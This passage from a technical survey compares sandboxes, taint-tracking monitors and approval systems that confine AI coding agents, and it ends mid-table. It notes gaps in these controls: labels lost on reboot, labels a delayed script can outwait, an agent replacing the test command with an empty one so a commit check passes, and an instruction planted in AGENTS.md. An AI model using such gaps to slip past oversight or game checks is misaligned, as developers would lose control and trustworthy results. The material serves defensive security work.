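4. "npm test" tries to start the test runner. The supervisor holds the exec call, and the function recognises the name and empties the list of allowed hosts.
5. The test runner starts without network access. The supervisor also refuses new connections from other processes in the sandbox, including any that the install hook left running.

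Wang and Zheng also want to remove the tests' write access to the package folder. Their sample function can block a path, but it doesn't show how to make the folder read-only, which the tests would still need to read.

The supervisor makes connections itself because the child could otherwise change the destination after the supervisor had checked it. A program keeps the destination address in its own memory and passes the kernel a pointer to it. If the supervisor checked the address there and told the kernel to continue, the kernel would read the memory again, and another thread might have changed it in between. The supervisor therefore copies the address once, checks the copy and uses it to connect.

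This makes the supervisor a deputy in Hardy's sense, but unlike Hardy's compiler, it checks each destination against the child's limits before it acts.

Sandlock can also filter web requests to an approved host by method and path, so a developer could let npm download packages but block requests to publish them. For encrypted connections, the sandboxed programs have to trust a certificate from Sandlock so that its proxy can read the traffic.

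### Program arguments as a signal

The function above looks for the name "testrunner" in the arguments of an exec call. Like other checks at exec, it misses renamed programs and code that runs inside an existing process. Wang and Zheng therefore treat arguments as "an observation signal, not a boundary", and the file, system-call and network limits form the boundary.

This is a sensible use of unreliable information, because a wrong guess does limited harm. If the function misses the start of the tests, the processes keep the access they had during installation but gain no more. If a hook starts something called "testrunner" too early, npm loses its network connection and the installation fails. A rule that gave a program more access because of its name would be much riskier.

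As with sudo, the arguments could change after the check. Sudo compares them again afterwards, whereas Sandlock reads the arguments only after pausing every process and thread that could change them. If it can't pause every one of these, it refuses to start the program.

### Separate limits for each stage

Sandlock can also run a task as a chain of separately restricted commands. In Wang and Zheng's example, the first command is allowed to read a private data file and passes the text to a second command, which converts it to capital letters. The second command can't open the file, so an attacker who took control of it would get only the text it received.

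They intend this partly as a defence against prompt injection, in which text from a file or web page redirects an agent. The most dangerous combination is access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. A developer could block network access for the stage that reads untrusted text, and keep private data away from the stage that has network access.

The developer still has to divide the task sensibly. Sandlock also doesn't check the content that one stage passes to the next, so a compromised stage can send misleading text along the permitted route.

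### Speed and testing

A sandbox for an agent has to start quickly, because an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute. Wang and Zheng measured the time to run a program that only prints text. Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds, for a total of about 6. Docker took 44 times as long, or roughly a quarter of a second.

Docker is an easier comparison than bubblewrap, which starts much faster and which Claude Code, Codex and Zed all use on Linux. Wang and Zheng list a startup time of about 30 milliseconds for bubblewrap and a similar tool, but their benchmark charts include only Docker and an unsandboxed run for comparison.

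For throughput, they used Redis, a database that handles many small requests:

| Measure | No sandbox | Sandlock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writes per second | 75,500 | 75,200 |
| Reads per second | 73,900 | 74,200 |
| 99th-percentile response time | 0.49 ms | 0.51 ms |

The differences are within the normal variation between runs. Docker reached about 76% of the unsandboxed speed. But this test used Sandlock's default fixed rules, which the kernel mostly handles alone. When the supervisor handled each message, a round trip between two sandboxed programs took 55 microseconds instead of 20. The extra time hardly matters when downloading a package, which takes far longer.

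Results from a database that runs continuously are also a poor guide to builds, which start many programs. The closest figure is from a test that created 1,000 restricted processes in about 530 milliseconds. At that rate, the 23,600 processes in the Linux kernel build described earlier would take about 12 seconds to create. The build started them in 14 seconds, so a supervisor that handled them one at a time could slow it considerably. This is only a rough estimate, and the web shop's tests would start far fewer processes.

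Wang and Zheng call their evaluation preliminary. They ran it on one computer with a laptop processor. Python, make, Node and the test program pytest worked without changes once they had access to their temporary directories, but Wang and Zheng have yet to study compatibility more broadly.

They also ran ten checks of whether Sandlock enforced its rules, and it passed all ten. For example, it blocked reads and writes outside the permitted directories and a connection to a host that wasn't on the list. These checks show that the rules work in simple cases, but none of them covers a determined attempt to escape or the change of limits between installing packages and running the tests.

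## ActPlane, Agent-Warden and AgentLoupe: labels that follow processes and files

An inherited sandbox limits a process tree, but the files those processes write can remain after they exit. Suppose the web shop's test runner writes a script into the project folder, and a scheduled job runs it that night. The job descends from the system's scheduler, so the harness's limits don't apply and the job runs with the developer's full authority.

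Taint tracking handles this by labelling files as well as processes. A label records what has influenced a process or file. When a labelled process writes a file, the file gets the label, and so does any process that later reads or runs it. A rule about the label then covers the scheduled job, even though the agent never started it. In the earlier notation, labels extend T from a command's descendants to every process that uses files those descendants wrote.

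### HiStar and Flume

ADEPT-50, a late-1960s system, changed labels automatically as programs used labelled data. For decades afterwards, operating systems let only security administrators remove labels. Research systems of the 2000s let ordinary programs create labels and decide who could remove them.

*Making Information Flow Explicit in HiStar* (Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and colleagues, 2006) presented HiStar, an operating system with its own small kernel. A later journal version of the same title explains HiStar's labels using the example of a virus scanner. The scanner has to read all of a user's files, and it starts many helper programs to decode them, much as a build starts compilers and linkers. The scanner has over 40,000 lines of code, so checking it by hand would be slow and expensive.

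In HiStar, the user's private files carry a label, and the scanner must take on that label before it can read them. From then on, neither the scanner nor its helpers can send anything to the network or to an unlabelled process. A separate 110-line program called wrap is allowed to remove the label, and it passes the scanner's result to the user's terminal. To keep the files private, the user has to trust wrap and the kernel but not the scanner.

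Removing a label in this way is declassification. Wrap controls where the scanner's result goes, but it can't determine what the result reveals. Publishing even one bit, such as whether any file is infected, would be hard to do safely, because a malicious scanner could use that bit to reveal something else.

Krohn, Yip and colleagues (2007), in *Information Flow Control for Standard OS Abstractions*, brought similar labels to Linux with a system named Flume. Let S(p) be the set of secrecy labels on process p. If neither process has special rights, p can send data to q only when

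S(p) ⊆ S(q)

In their example, Bob doesn't trust his text editor, so he puts a label b on his private files. The editor can add b to its own set and then read the files. The network's set is always empty, and {b} is not a subset of the empty set, so the editor can no longer send anything over the network.

Each label t comes with two rights, t+ to add it and t− to remove it. Every process holds b+, but only Bob's shell holds b−, which lets the shell show the editor's text on his terminal.

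Flume and HiStar also have integrity labels, which work the other way round. A process with the integrity label "vendor-certified" may read only files that carry the same label. If the web shop's scheduled job ran with this label, it couldn't read the test runner's script.

A Flume process has to request each change to its labels. Krohn and colleagues rejected automatic changes because they can leak information. Suppose a process that knows a secret bit sends a message to a second process only if the bit is 1. If the message automatically labels the second process, that process can no longer write to a public file, and anyone watching the file can infer the bit from the missing write.

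Flume's confined processes can't use fork. They call spawn instead, which by default gives the new process the caller's labels and none of its open files. The caller can give the child different labels only if it could have changed to them itself. A process therefore can't drop a label by starting another process unless it already has the right to remove that label.

To test Flume, Krohn and colleagues adapted MoinMoin, a wiki with about 91,000 lines of code. They changed about 1,000 lines and wrote a security module of about the same size. The changes closed at least three security holes but made the wiki 43% slower at serving pages and 34% slower at saving them.

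A coding agent's build tools never request label changes because their developers didn't design them to use labels. The 2026 systems therefore change labels automatically, even though this allows the leak that Flume avoids.

### How a label reaches an unrelated process

ActPlane, Agent-Warden and AgentLoupe all use eBPF, a Linux feature for running small, checked programs inside the kernel when something happens, such as a fork or a file write. Let L(x) be the set of labels on x. In general terms, labels spread as follows:

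```
fork:     L(child)      = L(parent)
exec:     L(process)    = L(process) ∪ L(program file)
write:    L(file)       = L(file) ∪ L(process)
read:     L(process)    = L(process) ∪ L(file)
connect:  L(connection) = L(connection) ∪ L(process)
```

Here is how they apply to the script in the web shop, with a single label named AGENT:

| Step | What happens | Where the label is afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
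| 1 | The developer starts the agent | harness |
| 2 | The harness starts a shell, npm and the test runner | all of these processes |
| 3 | The test runner writes backup.sh | also on backup.sh |
| 4 | The agent's processes exit | only on backup.sh |
| 5 | The scheduler starts a new shell | only on backup.sh |
| 6 | The new shell reads backup.sh | backup.sh and the new shell |
| 7 | The new shell tries to contact a server | a rule about AGENT can now apply |

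At step 5 the new shell looks like any other scheduled job, and only the read at step 6 connects it with the agent. The label lets a rule treat the script as the agent's work, but it doesn't show whether the script is harmful, since the developer might have asked the agent to write a backup script.

A system has to watch every way a file can run. The kernel loads a compiled program at exec, but a shell or a Python interpreter usually reads a script as ordinary data. linprov is a small tool that marks files written by any process that has used the network. It logs the execution of marked files and can block it. Version 0.3.0 also checks scripts that an interpreter reads, which the check at exec misses.

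File labels don't help with the web shop's registry token, because the token is in an environment variable. Every process in the tree receives it at exec without reading a file, so nothing triggers a label.

### ActPlane's rule language

ActPlane, published in June 2026, combines labels with rules about the order of events. A policy first defines its labels, each of which has a program, a file or a network address as its source. Each rule names an action and one of three effects. "Notify" sends the agent a message and lets the action go ahead. "Block" refuses the action before it happens, and "kill" ends the process just after it.

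This version of ActPlane's "tests before commit" rule uses the web shop's commands:

```
source AGENT = exec "claude"

rule tests-before-commit:
  kill exec "git" "commit"
    if AGENT
    unless after exec "npm" "test" exits 0
           since write "**/*.js"
  because "Run `npm test` before committing."
```

- `source AGENT = exec "claude"` puts the label AGENT on any process that runs Claude Code. Its descendants get the label at fork.
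- `kill exec "git" "commit"` ends a process that starts git with the argument "commit".
- `if AGENT` limits the rule to labelled processes, so the developer can still commit from an ordinary terminal.
- `unless after exec "npm" "test" exits 0` makes an exception once "npm test" has finished with exit code 0, the usual sign of success.
- `since write "**/*.js"` cancels the exception when a process changes a JavaScript file.
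- `because` gives the message that the agent receives.

Suppose the agent edits the shopping cart's code and runs the tests, and they fail. A commit at this point would trigger the rule. The agent fixes the code and reruns the tests. They pass, so the commit goes through. If the agent then edits another JavaScript file, it has to rerun the tests before the next commit.

A rule on the command text can't do this reliably because it would miss a commit inside a script. ActPlane's rule applies when git starts, however many programs lie between git and the agent. And a sandbox doesn't normally record whether the tests have passed since the last edit.

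The rule still depends on names. A program that creates a commit through a library never starts git, so the rule wouldn't match. The agent could also edit the package file so that "npm test" runs an empty command, which succeeds. That edit wouldn't cancel the exception, because the package file isn't a JavaScript file. If a developer added the file to the `since` clause, the agent would only have to run the same empty test again.

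The project page for *ActPlane* shows a similar rule without `exits 0`, which would permit the commit even after a failed test run.

ActPlane needs root privileges to load its programs into the kernel, then runs the agent under the developer's ordinary account. The loader checks whether the kernel has BPF-LSM enabled, the feature that lets eBPF programs block an action before it happens. Without BPF-LSM, rules can trigger a notification or kill a process, but they can't block the action.

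ActPlane's developers tested whether its language could express 607 real rules for agents, taken from software projects and all concerning actions the kernel can observe. A coding agent translated every rule into a form that ActPlane's compiler accepted, for under three cents each. About 66% of the resulting clauses only notify, 29% block and 5% kill. About 55% of the instructions in the larger collection were outside ActPlane's reach, such as requirements about what a file should contain.

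### Labels as bits

The kernel has to update labels at every fork, read and write, so the update must be fast. ActPlane stores each set of labels as a 64-bit number, with one bit per label. If bit 1 stands for AGENT and bit 2 for SECRET, the last two bits change like this when the agent's test runner reads a secret file:

```
test runner before:   01
secret file:          10
test runner after:    01 OR 10 = 11
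```

Combining two sets takes a single OR operation, however many labels they contain. The format allows at most 64 labels, and the prototype supports 128 rules. No project in the collection had more than 66 instructions, so both limits seem adequate for now.

ActPlane slowed whole workloads by 1.9% to 8.4%. With 100 rules, the time to open a file rose from 0.6 to 13.4 microseconds, which would add only about an eighth of a second to a compilation that opened 10,000 files.

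### Domains that can only add rules

An agent may want stricter limits for part of its work, for example when it hands a task to a second agent. ActPlane groups processes into policy domains. Each domain covers a process tree and has a parent domain:

policy(D) = policy(parent(D)) + local(D)

Suppose the developer's policy for the web shop forbids the agent from pushing code to the server. The agent starts a second agent to write tests and adds a local rule that the second agent may write only in the tests folder. The second agent can't push code or write outside that folder. If it creates its own domain, it can add rules there, but it can't remove either of the two existing rules.

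The formula resembles Landlock's layers, where each new layer can only reduce what a process may do. Adding a rule to ActPlane is less obviously safe because its rules have exceptions. If an inherited rule makes an exception for an earlier event or label, a child domain could try to create a label that satisfies the exception. A checker in the kernel examines each addition and rejects any that would bypass an inherited rule in this way.

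Whoever writes a rule can later disable it and clear its labels, but only in their own domain and the domains below it. So an agent can tighten its own limits and later relax them without asking the developer, while the developer's rules stay in force. In a test on 21 coding tasks, the agent managing the policy made 110 such changes while the tasks were running.

### Testing ActPlane on indirect violations

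The ActPlane evaluation covered 38 rules from 15 projects. For each rule, an agent wrote five traces, or records, of realistic coding work. Two complied with the rule, although one resembled a violation. The other three broke it through a direct tool call, a script, or a supporting file that a harmless-looking command ran. The agent knew nothing about the systems under test.

The developers replayed all 190 traces and let the tested agent continue for up to five more steps. They compared ActPlane with a model that reviews each tool call, with text patterns like those in Claude Code's hooks, and with FIDES, which tracks labels on data passing through an agent's tools. They also ran ActPlane without its explanatory messages.

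| System | Correct decisions | Violations handled correctly, of 114 | Compliant traces wrongly disturbed, of 76 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model reviewing tool calls | 48.4% | 44 | 28 |
| Text patterns | 45.3% | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES | 48.9% | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 53.7% | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 75.8% | 86 | 18 |

All the systems did about equally well on direct violations. The three that work on tool calls scored close to zero when a supporting file contained the violation, because the tool call, such as `npm test`, looked harmless.

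ActPlane detected about three quarters of the violations whether or not it gave the agent a reason. When it detected a violation, the agent changed course in 97.7% of cases if it received a reason, compared with 31.4% if it received only a generic refusal.

The scoring favours explanations, however. A language model judged each outcome and was told to count a violation as handled only if the agent became aware of it. A silent block could therefore count as a failure even though it had prevented the action, while a visible warning could count as a success after the action had gone ahead. This is a reasonable way to measure how well a system steers a well-meaning agent, but a poor way to measure what a malicious install hook could still do, because a warning doesn't change the hook's behaviour.

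The judge was told whether each trace really broke its rule, so it had less to decide, which reduces the concern that it was the same model as the tested agent. The developers checked the cases the judge had flagged, plus 50 random ones, and agreed with the judge on all of them. Repeating the test with a different model gave ActPlane 77.4%.

The 18 false alarms are a more practical concern, since they affected nearly a quarter of the compliant traces. In 17 of them, the translation of the rule into ActPlane's language was too broad. Without explanations there was only one false alarm, presumably because a mistaken notification has no effect if the agent never sees it. Translations that were too narrow caused missed violations. After the translating agent saw what it had missed and revised the rules once, 26 of the 28 failures were handled correctly. The revised rules were tested on the same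 traces the agent had learned from, so they may work less well on new ones.

A second test used 361 office and system-administration tasks, each with an instruction to do something unsafe. A model wrote the rules in advance from the task description alone. Without ActPlane, the agent took an unsafe action in 106 tasks, and ActPlane stopped it in 78 of them. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had ended safely without it. In some of the 28 cases it missed, the rules covered the right target, but the agent uploaded a file or changed a database through a separate service, a route ActPlane didn't monitor.

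### Agent-Warden: marking the parent when a child exits

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, describe a monitor that uses a single mark, meaning roughly "connected with the agent". It has four rules:

1. A child process inherits its parent's mark at fork and keeps it at exec.
2. A marked process marks every ordinary file that it writes.
3. A marked file marks every process that reads it.
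4. When a marked child process exits, its parent becomes marked.

They also write the rules as one equation:

τ(t+1) = τ(t) ∨ (τ(t) ⊗ C(t))

Here τ(t) is a row of zeros and ones, with one entry for each process and file, where one means marked. C(t) is a table representing the latest event. For a write, it has a single one, in the position that leads from the process to the file. The product ⊗ carries the process's mark to the file, and ∨ (OR) adds it to the existing marks, so an entry that becomes one never goes back to zero.

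The fourth rule treats a marked child process as having influenced its parent. Agent-Warden needs this rule because a child often returns its results to its parent through a pipe, a direct connection between two programs, and Agent-Warden doesn't track pipes.

In the main test, an agent's script wrote a temporary file and another program renamed it. The file stayed marked because Agent-Warden attaches the mark to the inode, the kernel's record of the file, rather than to its name. A separate monitoring script on the same computer later started the program cat, which became marked when it read the file. When cat exited, the monitoring script became marked too. The script then wrote to a log, and Agent-Warden could connect that log with the agent. Langfuse, a tool that records what an agent's own software reports, showed nothing after the agent's part had ended.

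Cui and colleagues ran this scenario 30 times for each combination of two ways of storing the marks and two kinds of processor. Agent-Warden found the complete chain every time. This is good evidence that the rules work as designed, but the scenario was built to test exactly those rules. The slowdown was 0.2% to 1.1% on a desktop processor and 3.5% on a smaller ARM one.

The exec rule seems to leave a gap. A process keeps its existing mark when it loads a new program, but the rules don't give it the program file's mark. If the agent compiles a program, an unmarked process that later runs it may stay unmarked. The web shop's backup script wouldn't have this problem, because the shell reads it as data.

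### AgentLoupe: a separate label for each prompt

Agent-Warden can connect an event with an agent, but a developer investigating the backup script would also want to know which request led to it. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each new prompt to the model its own numbered label. It reads the agent's messages to the model just before encryption and the replies just after decryption, so it can recognise a new prompt without any change to the agent's software.

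From there, the label spreads at fork, file writes and exec. A process receives a file's label when it opens the file, even if it reads nothing. AgentLoupe also stores labels on sockets, so a process that receives a message can get the sender's label. Agent-Warden has no equivalent of these socket labels. AgentLoupe has no rule that labels a parent when its child exits.

One case study resembles the nightly job in the web shop. A compromised agent wrote a script and added it to the system's schedule. The scheduler later ran the script, which opened a network connection. AgentLoupe traced the connection back to the request that had produced the script. AgentSight, an earlier monitor, couldn't make this link because it follows the agent's process tree and looks for events close together in time.

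In the other case, one session wrote an instruction into AGENTS.md, a project file that coding agents read for guidance. A later session read the file and ran a command that its user hadn't asked for. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file. Neither the kernel nor an interpreter runs AGENTS.md as a program, so a check on executable files would have missed it.

Bao and colleagues timed three tasks with Claude Code, averaging five runs each:

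| Task | No monitoring | AgentLoupe | Slowdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding a repository | 167.1 s | 174.7 s | 4.5% |
| Writing a program | 100.4 s | 108.4 s | 8.0% |
| Compiling a program | 23.0 s | 24.8 s | 7.7% |

Compiling with label spreading switched off took no longer than compiling with no monitoring, so nearly all of that slowdown comes from label spreading. The figures aren't directly comparable with Agent-Warden's, which come from a different workload.

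Agent-Warden and AgentLoupe don't block anything. Agent-Warden records a graph of events, with blocking left to future work. AgentLoupe passes its records to a language model that looks for signs of an attack. The model recognised both staged cases, but Bao and colleagues haven't measured how often the labels are wrong or missing, or how accurate the model is on ordinary work. With either system, the developer would learn what the backup script did only after it had run.

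| | ActPlane | Agent-Warden | AgentLoupe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A label stands for | a source that the policy names | the monitored agent | one prompt |
| Watches network connections | yes | no | yes |
| A child's exit marks its parent | no | yes | no |
| Can stop an action | yes | no | no |

### Over-tainting

Labels tend to accumulate, because a system that can't see inside a program has to assume that everything the program has read influences everything it writes. If this goes on long enough, most processes carry most labels and the labels no longer distinguish anything, which is called over-tainting. *HiStar*, a set of course questions from the University of Washington, gives the example of a web server that takes on Alice's label to read her files. If the same server then reads Bob's files, it carries both labels and can't send a page to either of them without a right to remove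 the other's label.

This could happen in the web shop within minutes. Suppose a rule labels the project's password file SECRET and blocks network connections by any process with that label. A test reads the file to log in to a database, and the test runner then writes a report. The report is now labelled SECRET, even if it contains only the words "all tests passed". The harness reads the report, gets the label too and can no longer connect to the model that runs the agent.

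Agent-Warden's fourth rule makes over-tainting more likely. If a developer uses cat to view a file that the agent has edited, cat becomes marked, and when it exits, the developer's shell becomes marked too. Every command the developer then runs in that terminal starts with the agent's mark.

Worse, when a process's parent exits first, Linux gives the process a new parent. This is often systemd, the program that starts a computer's background services. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that a later exit may be attributed to systemd. Under their first rule, every service systemd started afterwards would inherit the mark. This would do less harm in a monitor that only records events than in one that blocks them, but the resulting graph would be hard to use.

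HiStar and Flume rely on small trusted programs such as wrap to remove labels. For the web shop, such a program might read the test report and pass on only how many tests passed and failed. Somebody has to write a separate program for each kind of output, and it helps only if the output is simple enough to check. An agent usually needs the full error messages to repair a failing test, and those could contain a password.

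ActPlane's labels are permanent by default, but whoever writes a rule can clear that rule's labels. Its developers also mention that starting a fresh subprocess clears inherited labels. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the design, in which a child gets its parent's labels at fork. If starting a child cleared the labels, the test runner could read the passwords and pass them to an unlabelled helper, which could then use the network.

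The two statements could both be true if a fresh subprocess means one that a trusted launcher starts from outside the labelled tree, or if a new process can lose only the labels that its own domain created. The second reading fits ActPlane's rule that a domain can't clear inherited safety labels. In Flume, the parent must hold the right to remove each label that the child starts without, and ActPlane would need a similar condition. The new process must also receive none of the old one's data, or it would have the secret without the label.

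AgentLoupe limits the spread of labels by assigning a new one at every prompt. In the AGENTS.md case, the second session first received the old label from the file. When the user typed a request, AgentLoupe gave the session a new label and recorded a link to the old one. It also stops older labels from replacing newer ones and rejects labels from other sessions, but records each rejection. Users can exclude noisy files or set labels to expire after a time.

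This works for an investigation, because an investigator can follow the recorded links backwards. It would be unsafe as a basis for blocking, because an agent that had read a secret would lose the old label at the user's next prompt. Expiry is a problem even for an investigation, because if labels last a day, a script that waits two days will run without one.

Agent-Warden can lose labels unintentionally because it keeps a file's label only while the kernel holds the file's inode in memory. A restart or a shortage of memory can erase the label. If the developer restarts the computer before the nightly job, the backup script runs unlabeled. Linprov avoids this by storing its labels on disk with the files, and Cui and colleagues suggest the same for a later version. But labels that survive a restart accumulate. After a few months of work by a coding agent, most of the web shop's source files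 would carry the agent's label, and a rule about that label would apply to almost everything the developer ran.

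## ZTAC: approvals that cover one object and one use

*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) describes Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), a macOS prototype in which each approval covers one operation on one identified object and works once. ZTAC checks an action when the agent requests it, whereas a label follows a file after the agent has written it. Commey, the sole author, tested the prototype on a suite of attacks written for the purpose.

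### Names and objects

A request contains names, such as a path or a command. The object is whatever a name resolves to when the operating system or a program acts on that name.

Suppose the web shop keeps its current prices in prices.json, a symbolic link (a file that points to another file) to prices-spring.json. The agent asks to correct a price in prices.json, and the developer approves. Before the agent makes the edit, a scheduled job switches the link to the summer price list. The edit then changes the summer prices, which the developer never considered, even though the path matches the approval.

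Commands have the same problem. The package file determines what "npm test" runs, so the same text can run different code if that file changes. Commey finds such gaps in five places: paths, command arguments, the configuration inside repositories, files that other tools run later, and approvals themselves. ZTAC's rule is to decide on the object and then use only that object.

Some deployed agents already do this for files. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's file tools check both a link and its target against the permission rules, and when they open the file, they confirm that the path still leads to the same place. But these checks don't apply to a test runner that opens the file directly.

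### One connection to a broker

Claude Code's sandbox confines the commands the agent runs. ZTAC also confines the agent program, in a sandbox that Commey calls a cell. The agent can load its own program files, read its signing key and connect to one socket. It can't open the project's files, though it can see details such as a file's size, and it can't use the network or start other programs. Even its messages to the language model go through the socket.

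At the other end is the broker, a trusted program that acts for the agent. Suppose the web shop's policy requires approval for changes to price lists. The price correction then goes through six stages:

1. The broker authenticates the request. It checks the cell's signature and refuses a request that it has seen before or whose timestamp is more than 30 seconds off.
2. It resolves the path. It follows the link to prices-spring.json, checks that this file is inside the project and notes the file's inode.
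3. It decides by comparing the policy with prices-spring.json, whatever path the agent used. The policy can allow a request, refuse it or require approval.
4. It holds the request for review. The developer sees the resolved operation and the agent's stated reason, and approves it. The agent then sends the request again with the approval's identifier.
5. It executes the edit. It opens the project directory and goes down to the file one step at a time, refusing to follow any link on the way. Before replacing the file, it checks that this is the one it authorised.
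6. It records the result. It has already written a signed entry before the edit, and now adds another. Each entry includes a hash of the one before it, so a later change to the log is detectable.

The agent's stated reason has no effect on the broker's own decision, but it could still persuade the developer.

The broker is a deputy in Hardy's sense, because it uses its own access to act on names the agent supplies. In a capability system such as Capsicum, the agent could hold a reference to the price list and edit it directly. A ZTAC agent holds no such references, so it has to ask the broker for every read and write. This is slower, but the policy applies to every file the agent opens.

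### One policy for the broker and the programs it starts

The agent can also ask the broker to run a program, such as Python or git. A program may open many files that aren't listed on its command line, so the broker can't resolve them all in advance. Instead, the broker starts the program in a second sandbox, using a Seatbelt profile that it generates from the same policy.

The broker uses the first rule that matches a path, while Seatbelt uses the last. ZTAC therefore writes the rules in reverse order, as in this shortened example for files that hold passwords:

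```
Broker                     Sandbox
1. allow   .env.example    1. deny    .env.*
2. review  .env.*          2. allow   .env.example
```

The exception for the harmless example file applies in both places. In the sandbox, "review" becomes "deny" because a running program cannot request approval.

With a single policy, a developer doesn't have to block a file twice, as they do in Claude Code. Commey tested 52 combinations of path and access in both the broker and the sandbox. All gave the expected result, including three where the broker and the sandbox differ by design. When Commey left the path rules out of the sandbox and only confined programs to the project directory, seven more attacks succeeded.

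The stricter treatment of programs is inconvenient for tests. If the web shop's tests need a password from an ".env" file, the agent can get approval to read the file, but the tests still can't. Programs may read a protected file only if the agent itself wrote it through the broker and its content hasn't changed since.

ZTAC also identifies programs less precisely than files. The broker resolves a program's name to a binary it selected at start-up, and it checks the arguments and the working directory. It doesn't analyze what a script will do, which for "npm test" would require reading the package file and everything the tests load. The sandbox therefore provides most of the protection for programs.

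### What an approval covers

ZTAC ties each approval to four things:

- **The requester.** Another cell can't use it.
- **The parameters.** The agent must repeat the same request, with the same arguments.
- **The resolved object.** For the price list, this is the spring file. If the scheduled job switches the link first, the approval no longer matches.
- **The object's state, where relevant.** For a git commit, this includes the current branch, its latest commit and the staged changes, which are the changes marked for inclusion. If the agent stages anything else after the review, it needs a new approval.

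The approval also expires after ten minutes, and the broker marks it as used when first accepting it. When the agent presents an approval, the broker resolves the request again from scratch and compares the result with what the developer reviewed.

An early version of ZTAC tied approvals only to the request's parameters, and Commey found that an approval could then apply to a different file, much as in the price-list example. In the finished system, removing the checks on object and state let two more attacks succeed. The state check doesn't cover all the branches and files that a merge or rebase can depend on, so Commey claims the guarantee for commits but not for those commands.

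Other designs from 2026 also use single-use approvals. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for agents' permissions, treats an approval as spent even if the tool then fails. A retry may then need a second prompt, but the failed tool may already have done part of its work. The broker in *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) issues a ticket, checks the current state again just before acting and rejects a ticket that has been used. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) adds that the trusted broker should check the permit, use it up and carry out the action in a single transaction, unless the recipient redeems the permit itself. If the broker did these steps separately, a crash or a second request could come between them.

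OpenClaw, an open-source agent, already does something similar. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, approval for a command on a connected machine covers the working directory, the exact arguments and, where they apply, the environment and the program's full path. If the command runs a script, OpenClaw also tries to record that file, and it refuses to run the command if the file has changed since the approval. This recording is best-effort and covers only one file, but a test script usually loads many others.

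### Compared with "don't ask again"

Many prompts offer a longer-lasting answer. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, for example, describes a choice between approving an action once and approving that type of action. Claude Code's "don't ask again" answer for "npm test" differs from a ZTAC approval in almost every respect:

| | Claude Code: "don't ask again for npm test *" | ZTAC approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
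| Covers | any command that matches the text | one exact request |
| Who can use it | any session in the repository | one cell |
| Lasts | until someone removes the rule | ten minutes |
| Number of uses | unlimited | one |
| If the files behind it change | still applies | no longer matches, if ZTAC recorded them |

The saved rule is convenient for tests, which an agent may run twenty times in an afternoon. With single-use approvals, the developer would see twenty prompts and probably stop reading them. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) lists this as an open problem. One decision by the user may take several tool calls to carry out, and a call that stays within that decision shouldn't need another approval.

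ZTAC keeps the number of prompts down by running most programs without approval, since the sandbox already limits them. It prompts for commits, possible credentials, certain network addresses and a few other sensitive operations. Commey's test of 46 ordinary operations produced eight prompts. A simulated reviewer approved them all, so the test doesn't show whether a person would have read them carefully.

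More precise approvals don't by themselves limit child processes. Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, tested a token that tied each approval to seven recorded details, including the agent, the session and the tool. The token stopped a second agent from using the first one's approval, but it didn't help when a child process of the approved command did more than the command's text suggested. The command was still the one the user had approved, so every recorded detail matched.

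### No child processes

ZTAC deals with this by preventing any program that the broker starts from creating another process. The exception is git, which appears to be allowed to start its own helper programs.

The ban reduces T, the set of processes that a command starts, to a single program. Sudo's NOEXEC tag does the same, but leaves that program with all its authority. ZTAC also reduces that authority, A(p), because the sandbox limits which files the program can use and blocks network access.

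The ban on child processes also prevents a program from leaving anything running in the background after its request ends. This matters because the broker checks a file and replaces it in two separate steps, and another process could change the file in between. With the ban in place and the broker handling one request at a time, nothing the agent started earlier is still running during those steps. The developer's own editor could still change the file, and Commey doesn't claim to prevent that.

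Ordinary builds depend on child processes. In the web shop, "npm test" would fail as soon as npm tried to start a shell, so the test runner would never load. The agent might be able to start the test runner directly, but only if the runner kept all its tests in one process. "npm install" would fail even if it could start child processes, because it also needs the network.

The agent could instead ask the broker to start each program separately, but this would be too slow for a large build. ZTAC added at least 8.5 milliseconds to each program that Commey measured. Because the broker handles programs one at a time, this would add more than three minutes to the Linux kernel build described earlier. The agent would also have to decide what to compile and in which order, which is normally the build tool's job.

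Commey calls the ban "blunt" and suggests replacing it with a Linux cgroup, a kernel feature that tracks a group of processes. A child process starts in its parent's cgroup, and the system can end the whole group at once. A build could then start as many processes as it needed, and none would outlast the request. Unix's older process groups don't guarantee this, because a child can leave its group.

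This seems a better compromise, at least for builds. When Commey removed only the ban, no additional attacks succeeded. One more succeeded when Commey also removed the step-by-step path check, so the ban mostly served as a second layer of protection in these tests. But ZTAC has no Linux version yet, and its file rules would need a new mechanism there because Landlock can't allow a directory while excluding certain files inside it.

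Another approach is to keep the child processes and tell the approver about them. *Agent Approval Laundering* (2026) proposes adding a prediction of a command's indirect effects to the approval. On public projects held back for testing, the approval then omitted 3 indirect effects instead of 10. Those three omissions are a reason for caution, because a developer may trust an approval with an incomplete prediction more than one with no prediction.

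### Which workflows failed

Commey also tested seven complete workflows on a small Python project. Four succeeded: changing a feature, testing and committing it; doing the same for documentation; generating a report; and editing the editor's settings after a review. The other three failed for different reasons:

| Failed workflow | Reason |
| --- | --- |
| A build that starts another program | the ban on child processes |
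| Creating a Python virtual environment | the policy protects its metadata |
| Editing a file and committing with "git commit -a" | ZTAC doesn't support this option |

The ban was therefore the stated cause of only one failure. A virtual environment is a directory with its own Python interpreter and packages. ZTAC protects the files that define it because an editor may later run that interpreter. Python's usual command for creating a virtual environment starts a child process to install a package manager, so the ban might have stopped this workflow even without that protection.

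The third failure is easy to avoid. The "-a" option commits whatever the changed files contain when the command runs, which may differ from what the developer reviewed. The agent can instead stage the files before asking for approval to commit them, and this worked.

One failed build out of seven workflows probably understates the problem for the web shop. The successful workflows ran Python tests that didn't need child processes, whereas npm normally runs every project script through a shell.

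### Attacks and delays

Commey's suite contains 74 attacks. Each test checks whether the attack reached its goal, for example by looking for a changed file, and doesn't rely on the broker's own report.

| Configuration | Succeeded | Held for review | Blocked |
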